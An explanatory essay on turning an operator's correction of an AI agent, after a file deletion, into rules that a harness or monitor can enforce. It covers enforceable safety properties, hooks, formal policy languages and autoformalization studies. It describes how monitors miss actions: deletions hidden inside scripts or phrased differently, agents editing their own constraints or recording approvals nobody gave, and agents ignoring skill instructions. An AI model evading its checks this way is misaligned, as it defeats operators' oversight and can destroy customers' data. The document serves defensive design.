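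If everything on the left is true, the requirement must also be true. Zave writes that this framework, which the pair set out more fully in 1997, lets us determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully.

Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where nobody may enter without paying. The software receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it can't detect entries. However, every entry needs its own push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. So if the software locks the barrier in time to keep pushes from outnumbering coins, entries can't outnumber payments either.

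For "customers must not lose files", the specification might be that the harness refuses any command that deletes files from `/srv/app/uploads`. That fulfils the requirement only if all of these facts hold:

| Fact | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The customers' only copies are all in that folder | Some are in the folder of customer exports |
| The agent can delete files only through commands that the harness inspects | Another tool has its own access to the server |
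| The harness can tell which files a command would delete | The command starts a program whose effects its text doesn't reveal |
| Nothing except the agent destroys files | A disk fails |

If any of them is false, customers can lose files even when the check does exactly what its author specified. The last is false on every real server, so no rule for the agent can guarantee the requirement as it stands. Jackson and Zave had the same problem with the requirement that anyone who has paid can enter the zoo. No software could ensure this literally, because a police cordon might keep the visitor out. They reduced it to a requirement that the machine not prevent entry. The operator's wish needs to be reduced in a similar way, to "the agent must not destroy the customers' files".

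Jackson and Zave also keep wishes and facts in separate descriptions, which would help with agents' memory files. "The uploads get a nightly backup" could be a report or an instruction. If it is an instruction that nobody has carried out, an agent that mistakes it for a report may delete the only copy of an upload.

A requirement has to pass three tests before it can serve as a specification. The corrections in this table each fail one of them:

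| Test | Correction that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It mentions only things that the software has access to | "Don't delete anything a customer still needs" | The harness has no information about what customers need |
| It restricts only what the software directly controls | "Make sure customers keep their own copies" | That is up to the customers |
| It depends only on what has happened so far | "Don't delete files we'll want back next month" | Nobody knows yet which files those are |

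### Turning advice into something executable

AI researchers met the same gap when they tried to build programs that take advice. In *Operationalizing Heuristics*, Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979) described methods for turning well-defined advice that a program cannot execute into a form that it can, a process they called operationalization. Their test case was the card game Hearts. In each round, or trick, every player plays one card, and whoever plays the highest card of the suit led takes all the cards played. Some cards carry penalty points, so an obvious piece of advice is "avoid taking points".

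A player can't simply carry out that advice, because whether a card leads to points depends on what the others play. Mostow's program FOO rewrote it step by step. Cardiff University's *Example Learning System*, a set of lecture notes, gives the derivation in FOO's notation, which amounts to this:

| What happens | The advice afterwards |
|---|---|
| A person translates the sentence into FOO's notation | Avoid taking points during the trick |
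| FOO replaces "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions | Ensure that I take no points while the players play their cards and the winner takes them |
| FOO rules out the playing of cards as a way to take points | Ensure that I take no point cards when the winner takes the trick |
| FOO works out when that would happen | Do not win a trick that contains points |
| FOO replaces what the player can't know yet with what the player can decide | When following suit in a trick that may contain points, play a low card |

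Only the last version is executable, but it doesn't mean quite the same as the original. A low card can still win if the others are lower, and a high card is harmless once somebody has played a higher one. The rule therefore both undergeneralizes and overgeneralizes. The implication that Jackson and Zave ask for doesn't hold, and FOO could not have made it hold, because the missing facts are which cards the other players have.

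Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, accepts this by defining the result as an executable but "perhaps heuristic" procedure. One of his examples is "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left", which players can't follow as stated because they can't see their opponents' cards. In the running example, the agent likewise can't see that the backup is missing. Mostow's later program, BAR, could turn one piece of advice into very different procedures, but a user still had to choose among them. An operator who has said only "never do that again" must likewise choose among A to E.

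Jones (1990), in *Brainstormer*, objects that FOO built a complete problem solver out of advice before there was any game to play, whereas people give advice to somebody stuck on a particular problem and leave out whatever that situation makes obvious. Operator corrections depend on their situation in the same way.

### What a monitor can enforce

Whether a harness can enforce a rule about actions depends on the rule's form. Computer scientists have worked out which rules can be enforced by monitors, programs that follow another program's actions as it runs and step in when necessary.

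The central concept is the safety property. A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes final after a finite number of actions. In symbols, with σ and τ standing for traces:

`σ breaks the rule ⇒ σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that every τ that starts with σ′ breaks the rule`

"Never delete the uploads" is a safety property. The agent violates it as soon as it deletes them, and no later action undoes the violation, even restoring the folder from a backup.

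Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt the program can enforce nothing but safety properties. The argument rests on what such a monitor has to work with:

1. It follows a single run, so the rule has to judge each run without reference to other runs.
2. It has no information about the future. If an action breaks the rule and only a later action would put things right, the monitor can't wait for that action, because the run might end first.
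3. It has to step in after finitely many actions, so every violation has to show up by then.

Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Halting the whole agent is drastic, and a harness usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce the same rules if it notified the program instead of halting it.

A safety property can depend on what happened earlier. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" as soon as the program reads a file. In that state it stops any attempt to send. Reading D works in much the same way:

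| State | The agent proposes a deletion | The operator approves a deletion | Anything else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Block it | Move to "approval given" | Allow it |
| Approval given | Allow it and return to "no approval" | Stay | Allow it |

A usable version would also record which files the operator approved. Otherwise an approval for one temporary file would cover the uploads.

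Some safety properties still can't be enforced. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for access" is a safety property because a violation is final once the ten seconds are over. But time keeps passing after a monitor halts the program, so halting it doesn't prevent the violation. Schneider points out that replacing seconds with execution steps makes the rule enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. If an agent can edit the file that holds its own constraint, it can change or remove the constraint.

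### Monitors that can hold back and add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), asked what a monitor gains if it can do more than halt the program. Their edit automaton can also suppress or insert actions. They require it to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. A monitor that blocked every action would often be sound but not transparent.

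An edit automaton gets its extra power by telling the program that an action has succeeded while holding the action back. It releases the held actions once the sequence as a whole is legal, much as a database can make a group of changes visible only after the last one has gone through. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit" by letting no action take effect until the program performs the audit. This rule is not a safety property, because a run without an audit can always perform one later.

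Ligatti and colleagues use the term "infinite renewal properties" for the rules that this method can enforce. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to a point where it could legally stop. Every safety property is of this kind, but "close everything you open" is not. A program that always opens a new file before closing the previous one eventually closes each file, but after its first action at least one file is always open, so the monitor would hold back its actions forever.

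A monitor often can't pretend to carry out an AI agent's action while it decides whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because no one can reply to an email that wasn't sent. Most of an agent's steps have the same problem, since the model needs the real output of one command to choose the next. A harness could run the agent on a copy of the server's files and discard the copy if the result broke a rule, but it couldn't undo anything that had reached the outside world.

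### Sorting six corrections

These ideas separate corrections that sound equally reasonable:

| Correction | Kind of rule | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Never delete the uploads" | Safety property | Refuse the deletion |
| "Ask before deleting" | Safety property that depends on earlier events | Hold the deletion until the operator approves |
| "Clean up before you finish" | A safety property if it only restricts finishing, but not if it promises a cleanup | Refuse to let the agent finish, or do the cleanup itself |
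| "Answer faster on average" | A statement about many runs together | Measure the average, or enforce a limit on each answer |
| "Don't leak what you read" | A comparison between runs | Enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading |
| "Use better judgment" | No definition of a violation | Show it to the agent as guidance, or ask the operator for cases |

"Clean up before you finish" can mean that a cleanup will happen or only that the agent may not finish without one. Schneider separates the same two meanings in a rule for online shops. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing more. Likewise, a harness can keep the agent from finishing while its temporary files remain. But the agent may crash first, or the operator may shut it down, so anyone who needs the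 cleanup to happen should have the harness run it.

A limit on an average is harder to enforce than a limit on each response. In Wayne's example from *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, a single slow response proves that a program has broken a 10-millisecond limit on its maximum response time, but not on its average, since other runs may be fast enough to make up for it. A harness can replace the average with a limit on each answer. Given Schneider's point about clocks, that limit should count something the harness can withhold, such as tool calls. A limit of 20 calls per question will probably make an agent answer faster, but doesn't guarantee it, and may lead to worse answers to questions that need 30.

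A monitor cannot enforce "Don't leak what you read" exactly, because it can observe only the run that took place. Suppose the agent reads a customer's file and then writes to a supplier, "The order will be late." This reveals something about the file only if the agent would have written something else had the file been different. Schneider notes that monitors presented as preventing leaks in fact enforce a stricter rule that rules out leaks. The ban on sending after reading is one such rule. It would stop the leak, but also every harmless message the agent tried to send afterwards. An agent could not answer customers' emails under this ban, because it must read each email before replying.

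"Use better judgment" fails earlier, because nobody has said what would violate it. *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge* (Gruber, 1989) describes engineers who interviewed a physician to build a program that plans tests for patients with chest pain. The physician gave them advice such as "do the cheap, quick tests first". To use it, they needed to know what each test achieves, which goals matter at a given moment, and how to weigh cost against speed and diagnostic value. Gruber found that experts describe their decisions in particular cases much more easily than their general strategy. An operator who asks for better judgment could likewise name two or three bad decisions, each of which may lead to a rule that a harness can enforce.

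A language model could judge every action, and the harness could block the ones it classifies as bad judgment. That would make the rule a safety property, because a violation would be any action the model rejects. However, the harness would be enforcing the model's classifications, which the operator may disagree with.

### Where a harness can step in

A harness needs hooks to enforce any of this, and a hook's position in the run determines what it can still prevent. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events at which Claude Code can run outside code. These four show the range:

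| Event | When it occurs | What a check can still do |
|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call runs | Refuse the call |
| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call has succeeded | Examine the result and report a problem, but not prevent the action |
| `MessageDisplay` | While the user's screen shows the model's text | Affect only the display |
| `Stop` | When the model has finished responding | Send the agent back to work |

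The uploads need `PreToolUse`, since a check that runs after the deletion can only report it. `PostToolUse` suits rules about results that the agent can still repair, for example that edited code must follow the project's style. "Clean up before you finish" belongs at `Stop`. Rules about what the agent tells the user are awkward, because the text is already appearing on the screen before `Stop` occurs. If the agent delivers its answer through a tool, such as one that sends an email, `PreToolUse` can hold the answer back. (TellOnce, the system by Zhou and colleagues, also divides its checks among stages of the run.)

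Anthropic's own worked example is a hook against destructive commands. When the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the following happens:

1. Claude Code reaches the `PreToolUse` event and prepares a description of the call, with the tool's name and the full command.
2. A filter called the matcher compares the tool's name with "Bash", the tool that runs shell commands.
3. A narrower condition tests whether the command starts with `rm`. If it doesn't, the script never starts, which saves time.
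4. The script searches the command for the text `rm -rf`, finds it and returns "deny" with a reason.
5. Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

If the script doesn't find the text, it returns nothing, and the call goes on to the ordinary permission rules, which may still stop it. Anthropic stresses that returning nothing does not approve the call.

Like any blanket ban on `rm`, this script would also stop the agent from emptying the cache. And a check on a command's wording does not cover every way to get the same effect, much as Schneider warned about the many ways to send a message.

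By choosing where to save a hook, the operator decides how widely the rule applies, which the correction left open. A hook in the user's personal settings applies to all of that user's projects, one in a project's settings applies to that project, and one in the managed settings applies to the whole organization. All these hooks also run when a helper agent calls a tool, so the operator doesn't need to repeat the rule for each helper. Managed hooks come closest to meeting Schneider's requirement that a program be unable to interfere with its monitor, because nobody can switch them off from the user or project settings.

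### Programmatic and semantic checks

A hook can run a programmatic check, like the script above, or a semantic check by a language model. In Claude Code, a hook can run a script, prompt a model, or pass the check to a subagent, which is a second agent with its own task.

A programmatic check, such as comparing a path, takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, so the harness can run it before every tool call. A semantic check adds the delay and price of a model call each time, and a subagent doing the check may need several model calls.

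Programmatic and semantic checks also fail differently. A programmatic check treats the same command the same way every time, so its developer can reproduce a mistake, fix it and test the fix on old traces. But it doesn't account for a command's purpose, so it blocks harmless commands that happen to match, such as the earlier `grep` command that only searches a log. A semantic check can recognize that such a command is harmless, but its result can change with the phrasing of the question, and an attacker can manipulate it by planting text in the command or the trace. It also misses some cases it should catch, as Anthropic's classifier for risky commands did in the approval experiment.

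When violations are rare, even an accurate check can flag more harmless calls than real violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and two of them break the rule. A semantic check that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls would stop 1.8 violations on average, along with about ten harmless calls. If a programmatic filter first selects the 40 calls that could delete something, including both violations, the semantic check runs only on those 40 and produces about 0.4 false alarms on average. Its error rate would probably be higher on these calls, because harmless deletions resemble harmful ones, but even at 10% there would be fewer than four false alarms on average. However, the semantic check can't catch a violation that the filter misses.

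Neither kind of check can make up for missing evidence. The hook receives the command `rm -rf /srv/app/uploads`, which contains nothing about backups. A script that needs a list of backups fails visibly when the list is missing, but a language model may still answer confidently when asked whether anybody could restore the files. Its instructions should allow "cannot tell" as a verdict, and the harness should respond to that verdict by asking the operator. If the check returned nothing instead, the ordinary permission rules might let the deletion through. A subagent could look for a backup first, which is worth the extra work for a deletion but not for every command.

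The readings of "Never do that again" differ in what evidence they call for:

| Reading | Evidence needed | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| A: never run that exact command | The text of the command | Programmatic |
| B: never delete the uploads folder | Which files the command would delete | Programmatic |
| C: never delete files the agent did not create | The same, and who created each file | Programmatic, if the harness has recorded every file the agent created |
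| D: never delete files without asking first | The same as B, and what the operator has approved | Programmatic |
| E: never do anything irreversible without asking first | Whether anybody could undo the action | Semantic, or a programmatic list of actions known to be irreversible |

To enforce a rule like C, a harness may have to start collecting evidence in advance. Without a record of who created each file, it can't tell from the command, and the file's owner on the server may not help, because the agent and the web application may run under the same account. For E, checking a list of irreversible actions takes little compute and is predictable, but the list will omit some that nobody thought of. A semantic check could cover those, and the harness could use it only for actions that are neither on the list nor known to be harmless.

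## Writing the rule in a formal language

A harness can record all the evidence needed to check reading D, "never delete files without asking first": which files a command would delete and what the operator has approved. Before the harness can enforce D, somebody has to write it in a notation that a program can evaluate, and some notations can't express it.

### Reading D in four notations

The simplest notation is a text pattern. Anthropic's *Hookify* is a Claude Code plugin that keeps each rule in a short text file. The user can describe a rule in plain words, as in `/hookify Warn me when I use rm -rf commands`. Typing `/hookify` alone makes the plugin analyze the recent conversation and write rules for behavior that the user has corrected. In the format that Anthropic's *Writing Hookify Rules* sets out, an attempt at D might look like this:

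```
---
name: ask-before-deleting
enabled: true
event: bash
pattern: \brm\s
action: block
---
Ask the operator before deleting files.
```

The pattern matches any shell command that contains the word `rm` followed by a space. The plugin can either show a warning and let the command run, or block the command. Neither response satisfies D, because a warning doesn't wait for the operator and a block would stop the deletion even after the operator had approved it. The pattern also misses `find /srv/app/uploads -delete`.

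Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language in which a rule has a trigger, conditions to check, and a response. D fits it well:

```
rule @ask_before_deleting
trigger
    before_action
check
    deletes_files
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The harness checks this rule before every action. `deletes_files` is a predicate, a function that returns true or false, and `user_inspection` pauses the agent until the user allows or stops the action. A rule can also end the run, carry out a predefined action, or make the model re-examine its plan. Because the user approves the specific action about to run, nobody has to work out later which files an approval covered. The hard part is now writing `deletes_files`, which a person or a language model has to program in Python. If that function recognizes only `rm`, the rule misses other ways of deleting files, just as the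 text pattern does.

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for access policies, which determine whether somebody may perform an action on a resource. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use it to control agents that handle medical records. In a similar style, D becomes:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action, resource)
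when { context.tool == "delete_file" }
unless { context has session &&
         context.session has deletion_approved &&
         context.session.deletion_approved };
```

The first line allows everything, and the `forbid` policy overrides it for deletions without approval. Cedar keeps no state between requests, so the harness has to determine from the trace whether the operator has approved and pass the result in a field, here `deletion_approved`. Mondl and colleagues use a similar field for changes to medical records. It becomes true only after the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed.

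Small differences in a policy's wording can change what happens when a field is missing. The version above first tests whether the field exists, so it refuses the deletion if the harness omits the field. The corresponding policy by Mondl and colleagues applies only if the field is present and false, so the general permission would allow the change if the field were missing.

Temporal logic, the notation that LTLTalk used for its robot tasks, describes the order of events directly. In the symbols of Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, D is:

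`□( delete(f) ⇒ ◇⁻ approve(f) )`

- `□` means "always": the part in parentheses has to hold at every step of the trace.
- `⇒` means "only if" here: a deletion of f is acceptable only if the right-hand side is true.
- `◇⁻` means "at some earlier step".
- `f` stands for any file, and has to be the same file on both sides.

An equivalent version looks forward from the start of the trace:

`¬delete(f) W approve(f)`

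`¬` means "not" and `W` is "weak until", so the formula means that the agent must not delete f until f is approved. With weak until, the approval may never come, in which case the ban lasts for the whole run. Ordinary "until" would require approval eventually, so an agent that neither asked about f nor deleted it would break the rule.

Textbook temporal logic mostly concerns endless runs, but an agent's trace is finite. This doesn't affect D, because a harness can look back through the trace whenever the agent proposes a deletion. It does affect a rule such as "report every deletion afterwards", which uses `◇⁺` ("at some later step"), because the harness can't tell that the agent has broken the rule until the run ends.

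Once the operator has approved deleting a folder f, the formula for D lets the agent delete it again next week, after it has filled up with new files. To prevent this, the rule must also forbid deleting f again after each deletion until the operator gives a new approval.

| Notation | How it handles D | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hookify pattern | Blocks commands that contain certain text | Approval, and deletions in other words |
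| AgentSpec rule | Asks about each deletion as it comes up | The order of events, unless the Python predicate searches the trace |
| Cedar policy | Refuses a deletion unless a field records approval | Earlier events that the harness hasn't summarized in a field |
| Temporal formula | Requires an earlier approval of the same file | How to obtain the approval, and what counts as a deletion |

### Translating with a language model

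Few operators will write any of these by hand. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements, a job that language models have made much more practical. Besides the Cedar pipeline, two systems from 2026 illustrate it. *ContextCov* (2026) describes one that turns a software project's instruction files for coding agents into checks. VIGIL, the system by Li and Chen's team, does this for the written rules in "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that agents can load. The pipelines differ, but between them they contain these steps:

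1. Split the text into atomic statements that each make one demand and can stand alone. ContextCov rewrote "NEVER use npm run compile", for example, as "Block npm run compile commands", and stored it with the original sentence and the heading above it.
2. Ground the words in the agent's actual tools and arguments. VIGIL converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and part of the output. Reading a file then looks the same whether the agent used a shell command or a special tool. For D, "deleting" has to cover `rm`, `find -delete` and any file tool that can delete, and "asking" needs an event that records the operator's approval.
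3. Draft the rule in the formal language. VIGIL's prompt limits the model to words from the policy and from the events, and tells it not to judge whether the agent has broken the rule.
4. Check the draft with ordinary software. Cedar's tools find syntax errors, fields that don't exist, policies that contradict each other and policies that can never apply. The pipeline sends the errors back to the model, up to three times. ContextCov also gives each new check a trial run.
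5. Have a language model criticize the meaning. In the Cedar pipeline, one model compares the draft with the original text using a list of criteria, a second verifies its judgment, and the drafting model revises the policy.
6. Refuse whatever can't be grounded. VIGIL's model has to answer "Unsupported" in that case, and ordinary code rejects any statement that uses an unknown word.

Without the last step, a model asked to formalize "use better judgment" would have to invent a definition. Mondl and colleagues left out four of the eight sections of their medical policy because the rules in them govern what the agent says, such as how it presents itself, and not which tools it calls. ContextCov sends some such rules to a semantic check. One is a ban on using another component's storage keys, which can't be checked without understanding which code belongs to which component. Violations found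 by this check produce only a warning.

Grounding, which links a rule to the arguments of a command, made the biggest difference in Li and colleagues' experiments. Without it, VIGIL caught 63.9% of violations, down from 95.8%. Removing a structured intermediate form, which helps the model track order and tell objects apart, lowered the share only to 90.3%.

### Applying the formula to a trace

VIGIL applies the finished rule with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories.) Suppose the trace contains two events and the agent proposes a third:

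1. The operator approves deleting `/srv/app/tmp`.
2. The agent deletes `/srv/app/tmp`.
3. The agent proposes to delete `/srv/app/uploads`.

The solver receives these events as facts, plus one requirement for each: if the event is a deletion, an earlier event must approve the same path. Event 2 meets the requirement because event 1 approves its path. Event 3 doesn't, because the trace contains no earlier approval for its path, and VIGIL assumes that any approval missing from the trace never happened. The facts therefore contradict the requirement, so the harness blocks the deletion, and the solver identifies event 3 as the cause.

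The language model is not involved in this verdict. Solving took 0.27 seconds per trace on average. Writing the rules took about four seconds, but a harness could avoid that delay by storing the rules for reuse.

An agent can still hide an action from the solver. In one run, the agent started a script called `secure_archive.py`, which archived a file and deleted the original without the integrity check that the policy required between those steps. Both steps happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace. For the same reason, the formula for D would miss a deletion by a script whose contents the harness had not analyzed.

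### How well the systems work

Formal rules can be effective when people write them for known dangers. Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec rules for an agent that controls a robot arm. The rules covered ten kinds of hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules in force, the agent carried out none of the dangerous instructions, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

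They also gave risky instructions to a coding agent, which tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333. Of the other 89, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code it was asked for. The researchers acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run after finding them harmless. An operator would have had to review those too.

Rules written by a language model were less reliable. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, descriptions of the agents and some examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented a self-driving system from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. For the robot arm, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but it also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is normally the recall. One rule meant to protect configuration files covered only the files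 named in the examples. Another, based on the instruction "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", banned all pouring, so the agent couldn't water a houseplant.

ContextCov produced 788 checks for 12 software projects. Of the 781 written in Python, 780 had valid syntax, which suggests that syntax is no longer much of an obstacle. Getting the meaning right is still difficult. The checks reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code. When people examined a random sample of 384 without knowing the system's verdicts, they found that 82.8% were real and the rest were false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed.

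*ContextCov* also reports a test in which an agent running on GPT-5.2 worked on 300 coding tasks. The final code followed all the rules in 88.3% of tasks when the checks ran during the work, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file and 50.3% when another model reviewed its code. Part of this advantage arises because the same checks guided the agent and then measured compliance. The share of tasks in which the code fixed the problem is a fairer measure, and it rose from 53.0% with the file alone to 57.3% with the checks.

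Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. It caught 69 of those and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging each whole run without a formal rule, caught 48, and AgentSpec caught 34. The test set favored VIGIL, since the researchers kept only violations they could identify in the recorded run and excluded ambiguous rules. They also adapted the rules for AgentSpec themselves.

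In a separate test on 216 runs with published skills, 34 of VIGIL's 44 alarms were real. One of the skills, from the software company Databricks, tells the agent to stop if a required program is missing or outdated. The agent continued even though its version check didn't return the required result. The rule it broke has the same form as D, but requires a successful version check instead of an approval.

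The results of the Cedar pipeline are harder to interpret. Mondl and colleagues used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule safety policy for it and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. The pipeline covered more rules than that, but some of its Cedar policies came from the earlier researchers' code instead of the written policy. Mondl and colleagues also ran recorded traces through the policies. Among traces in which the agent tried to change a record, Cedar blocked 253 of 259 on ordinary tasks and all 99 on tasks designed to provoke violations.

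Mondl and colleagues take these figures as evidence of good coverage, but a single policy that refused every change would have scored slightly higher. The blocks may still be correct, because the written policy requires the user's confirmation before any change, and the Cedar version of that rule alone fired 416 times. But the test didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job under these policies.

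Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, step in even earlier. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call while the model is generating it, and makes the model try again if the call would break the specification. In their language, D could be written as:

`Before(delete(path = f1), True, approve(path = f2), f1 == f2)`

The agent may delete f1 only after an approval of f2, where f1 and f2 are the same path. `True` means the rule covers every deletion. In the paper's experiments, the tool `action_confirmed` records the user's approval. If the agent can call such a tool itself, it could record an approval that nobody gave, much as one agent in the inbox experiment wrote its own approval. For D, the harness should therefore create the record.

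Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for an online shop and an airline. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the ordinary shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks. With it, conformance rose to 100% in both, as one would expect from a system that lets no violating call through. The agent also completed slightly more of the shop tasks without breaking the policy, 80.5% compared with 76.5%.

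Kamath and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the specification from the plain-language policy and tested it on the shop tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Conformance was 100% and the share of tasks completed was 42.11%, both the same as with the human-written specification. They conclude that language models can write specifications for people who lack the expertise. But the generated specification tended to contain extra checks. The scores probably matched because these tasks never reached a case where the extra checks mattered, though other tasks might.

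### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a formal rule matches what the operator meant. A proof about the formal rule doesn't establish it. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally under Agent-C complies with the specification. For the operator to get what they wanted, a further statement has to be true:

`the agent complies with the formal rule ⇒ the agent does what the operator meant`

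If the translation of D counts only `rm` as a deletion, this statement is false. The agent can delete the customers' files by running `find /srv/app/uploads -delete`, even though the proof is still valid. If the reverse implication fails, the harness blocks actions that the operator would have accepted.

One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a skill that restricted "bulk" changes to a calendar. The model left out "bulk" when translating the rule, so the system flagged an agent for rescheduling a single event. The translated rule was grammatical, and the solver applied it correctly. *PolicyLLM* describes another system that uses a solver to validate its translations of written policies. That system had the best precision and recall of ten methods on a compliance benchmark, but only 0.77 and 0.72.

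Four remedies can help, and they find different mistakes.

A coverage check compares the original text with the formal rules to find anything the rules omit or add. Mondl and colleagues make this easier by labelling each Cedar policy with the section of the document or the line of code it came from. Comparing section by section would not have caught the missing "bulk", so the check has to compare individual words. For D, "never", "delete", "files" and "without asking first" should each correspond to something in the formula.

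Translating the rule back into plain words lets the operator judge it without learning the notation. The translator should be a person or model that hasn't seen the original sentence. Otherwise, the translation may repeat that sentence instead of describing the formula. The translation should also spell out the definitions. If "delete" covers only `rm`, it should read "The agent may not run `rm` on a file until you approve it" rather than "The agent may not delete a file until you approve it", so that the operator can see that the rule doesn't cover other ways of deleting a file.

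Labelled examples are actions with a known correct verdict, like the ten used to test readings B to E. They test the whole rule, including the code behind words such as "delete", but only on the cases somebody thought of. ContextCov has the model test each draft on sample cases and revise the draft if harmless cases trigger it. The model may make the same mistake when writing the rule and when judging the samples, so the operator should supply at least some of the verdicts.

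A solver can look for cases that nobody thought of. Given two independent translations, it can search for a trace that one allows and the other forbids:

`version 1 allows τ, and version 2 forbids τ`

Suppose version 1 is the formula for D and version 2 also requires a new approval for each deletion. The solver could return a trace in which the operator approves deleting a folder once and the agent deletes it twice. The software can turn that trace into a concrete question for the operator: "If you let me delete a folder, may I delete it again after it fills up?" If both versions contain the same mistake, the solver will find no difference.

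This table shows how the remedies would fare with four faulty versions of D:

| Fault | Coverage check | Translation back | Labelled examples | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The part about asking is missing, so the rule bans all deletions | Finds it | Finds it | Find it if one is an approved deletion | Finds it if the other version has that part |
| "Delete" covers only `rm` | Misses it | Finds it only if the definition is spelled out | Find it if one uses another command | Misses it if both versions share the definition |
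| One approval lasts forever | Misses it | May find it | Find it if one is a repeated deletion | Finds it if the other version requires a new approval |
| The rule refers to a tool that doesn't exist | Misses it | Misses it | Find it with any forbidden deletion | Not needed, because a check against the list of tools finds it |

Even together, all four mostly test whether the formula matches the sentence. If the operator meant B, a perfect translation of D is still the wrong rule. Labelled examples are a partial exception, provided the operator judges each action directly rather than inferring a verdict from the sentence.

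### Why translations tend to be too strict

Many of the errors in these studies made a rule stricter than its source. The model dropped "bulk" from the calendar rule, o1 banned all pouring, and the specifications generated for Agent-C contained extra checks. Other errors made a rule looser, such as o1's incomplete list of configuration files, and nobody has counted both kinds across systems. Overly strict rules are a plausible result of these pipelines, though, because a model can easily lose a qualification when it rewrites a sentence to stand alone. ContextCov's "NEVER use npm run compile" came from a section about validating TypeScript changes. The rewritten rule omits that context, so it is too broad if the author meant the ban to apply only there.

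Models can also tighten a rule to fit a few observations. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, had language models revise rules that predict when a self-driving system will behave safely. They warn that a revision can be grammatically valid and still contain changes that the requirement doesn't justify. Their worked example illustrates the risk. A rule predicts a safe run if the car is moving and the vehicle in front is less than 5 units away. A simulated run at a distance of 4.2 fails and a similar run at 4.0 succeeds, so the model lowers the limit to 4.1.

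The new limit fits both runs, but it is based on only those two. It also suggests that driving closer to the vehicle in front is safer, and a person would want an explanation before accepting that. Gaaloul and colleagues test each revision against all their labelled runs and look for contradictions with other rules. These checks can catch a limit that fits the data badly, but they can't provide a reason for one that fits by accident. A model that turns an operator's correction into a rule has even less evidence, since it often starts from one incident.

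ContextCov deliberately interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages) as a project-wide ban on the alternatives npm, yarn and bun. The argument is that a developer will notice a needless block and can correct the rule, but may not notice a missed violation. That is reasonable for D, since a missed deletion does far more harm than a needless block. But Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch the protection off entirely if it gets in the way too often.

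Anyone testing a translation of D should therefore include plenty of actions that it ought to allow, such as an approved deletion.

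## Revising rules without breaking earlier ones

Suppose the harness now enforces reading D, so the agent has to ask every night before it empties the cache. After a week the operator writes, "You don't need to ask about the cache." Somebody has to change D to let the agent empty the cache without asking, but without exposing the uploads that D exists to protect.

### Four kinds of revision

An exception leaves a rule in force but gives a different verdict in some of the cases it covers. A refinement keeps the rule's purpose and makes its wording or definitions more exact. A replacement puts a different rule in its place, and a retraction removes the rule without putting anything in its place. The verdicts on a few other actions show which kind of revision somebody has made:

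| What the operator writes about D | Kind of revision | Empty the cache | Delete the uploads | Overwrite a configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| "You don't need to ask about the cache." | Exception | Allow | Ask | Allow |
| "Overwriting a file counts as deleting it." | Refinement | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| "Stop asking. Move files to the trash instead of deleting them." | Replacement | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
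| "From now on you can delete files without asking." | Retraction | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Real messages are often less clear. "Stop asking me about every little thing" could make an exception for small deletions or retract the whole rule. If the software treats an exception as a retraction, the uploads lose their protection. The opposite mistake only leads to more questions.

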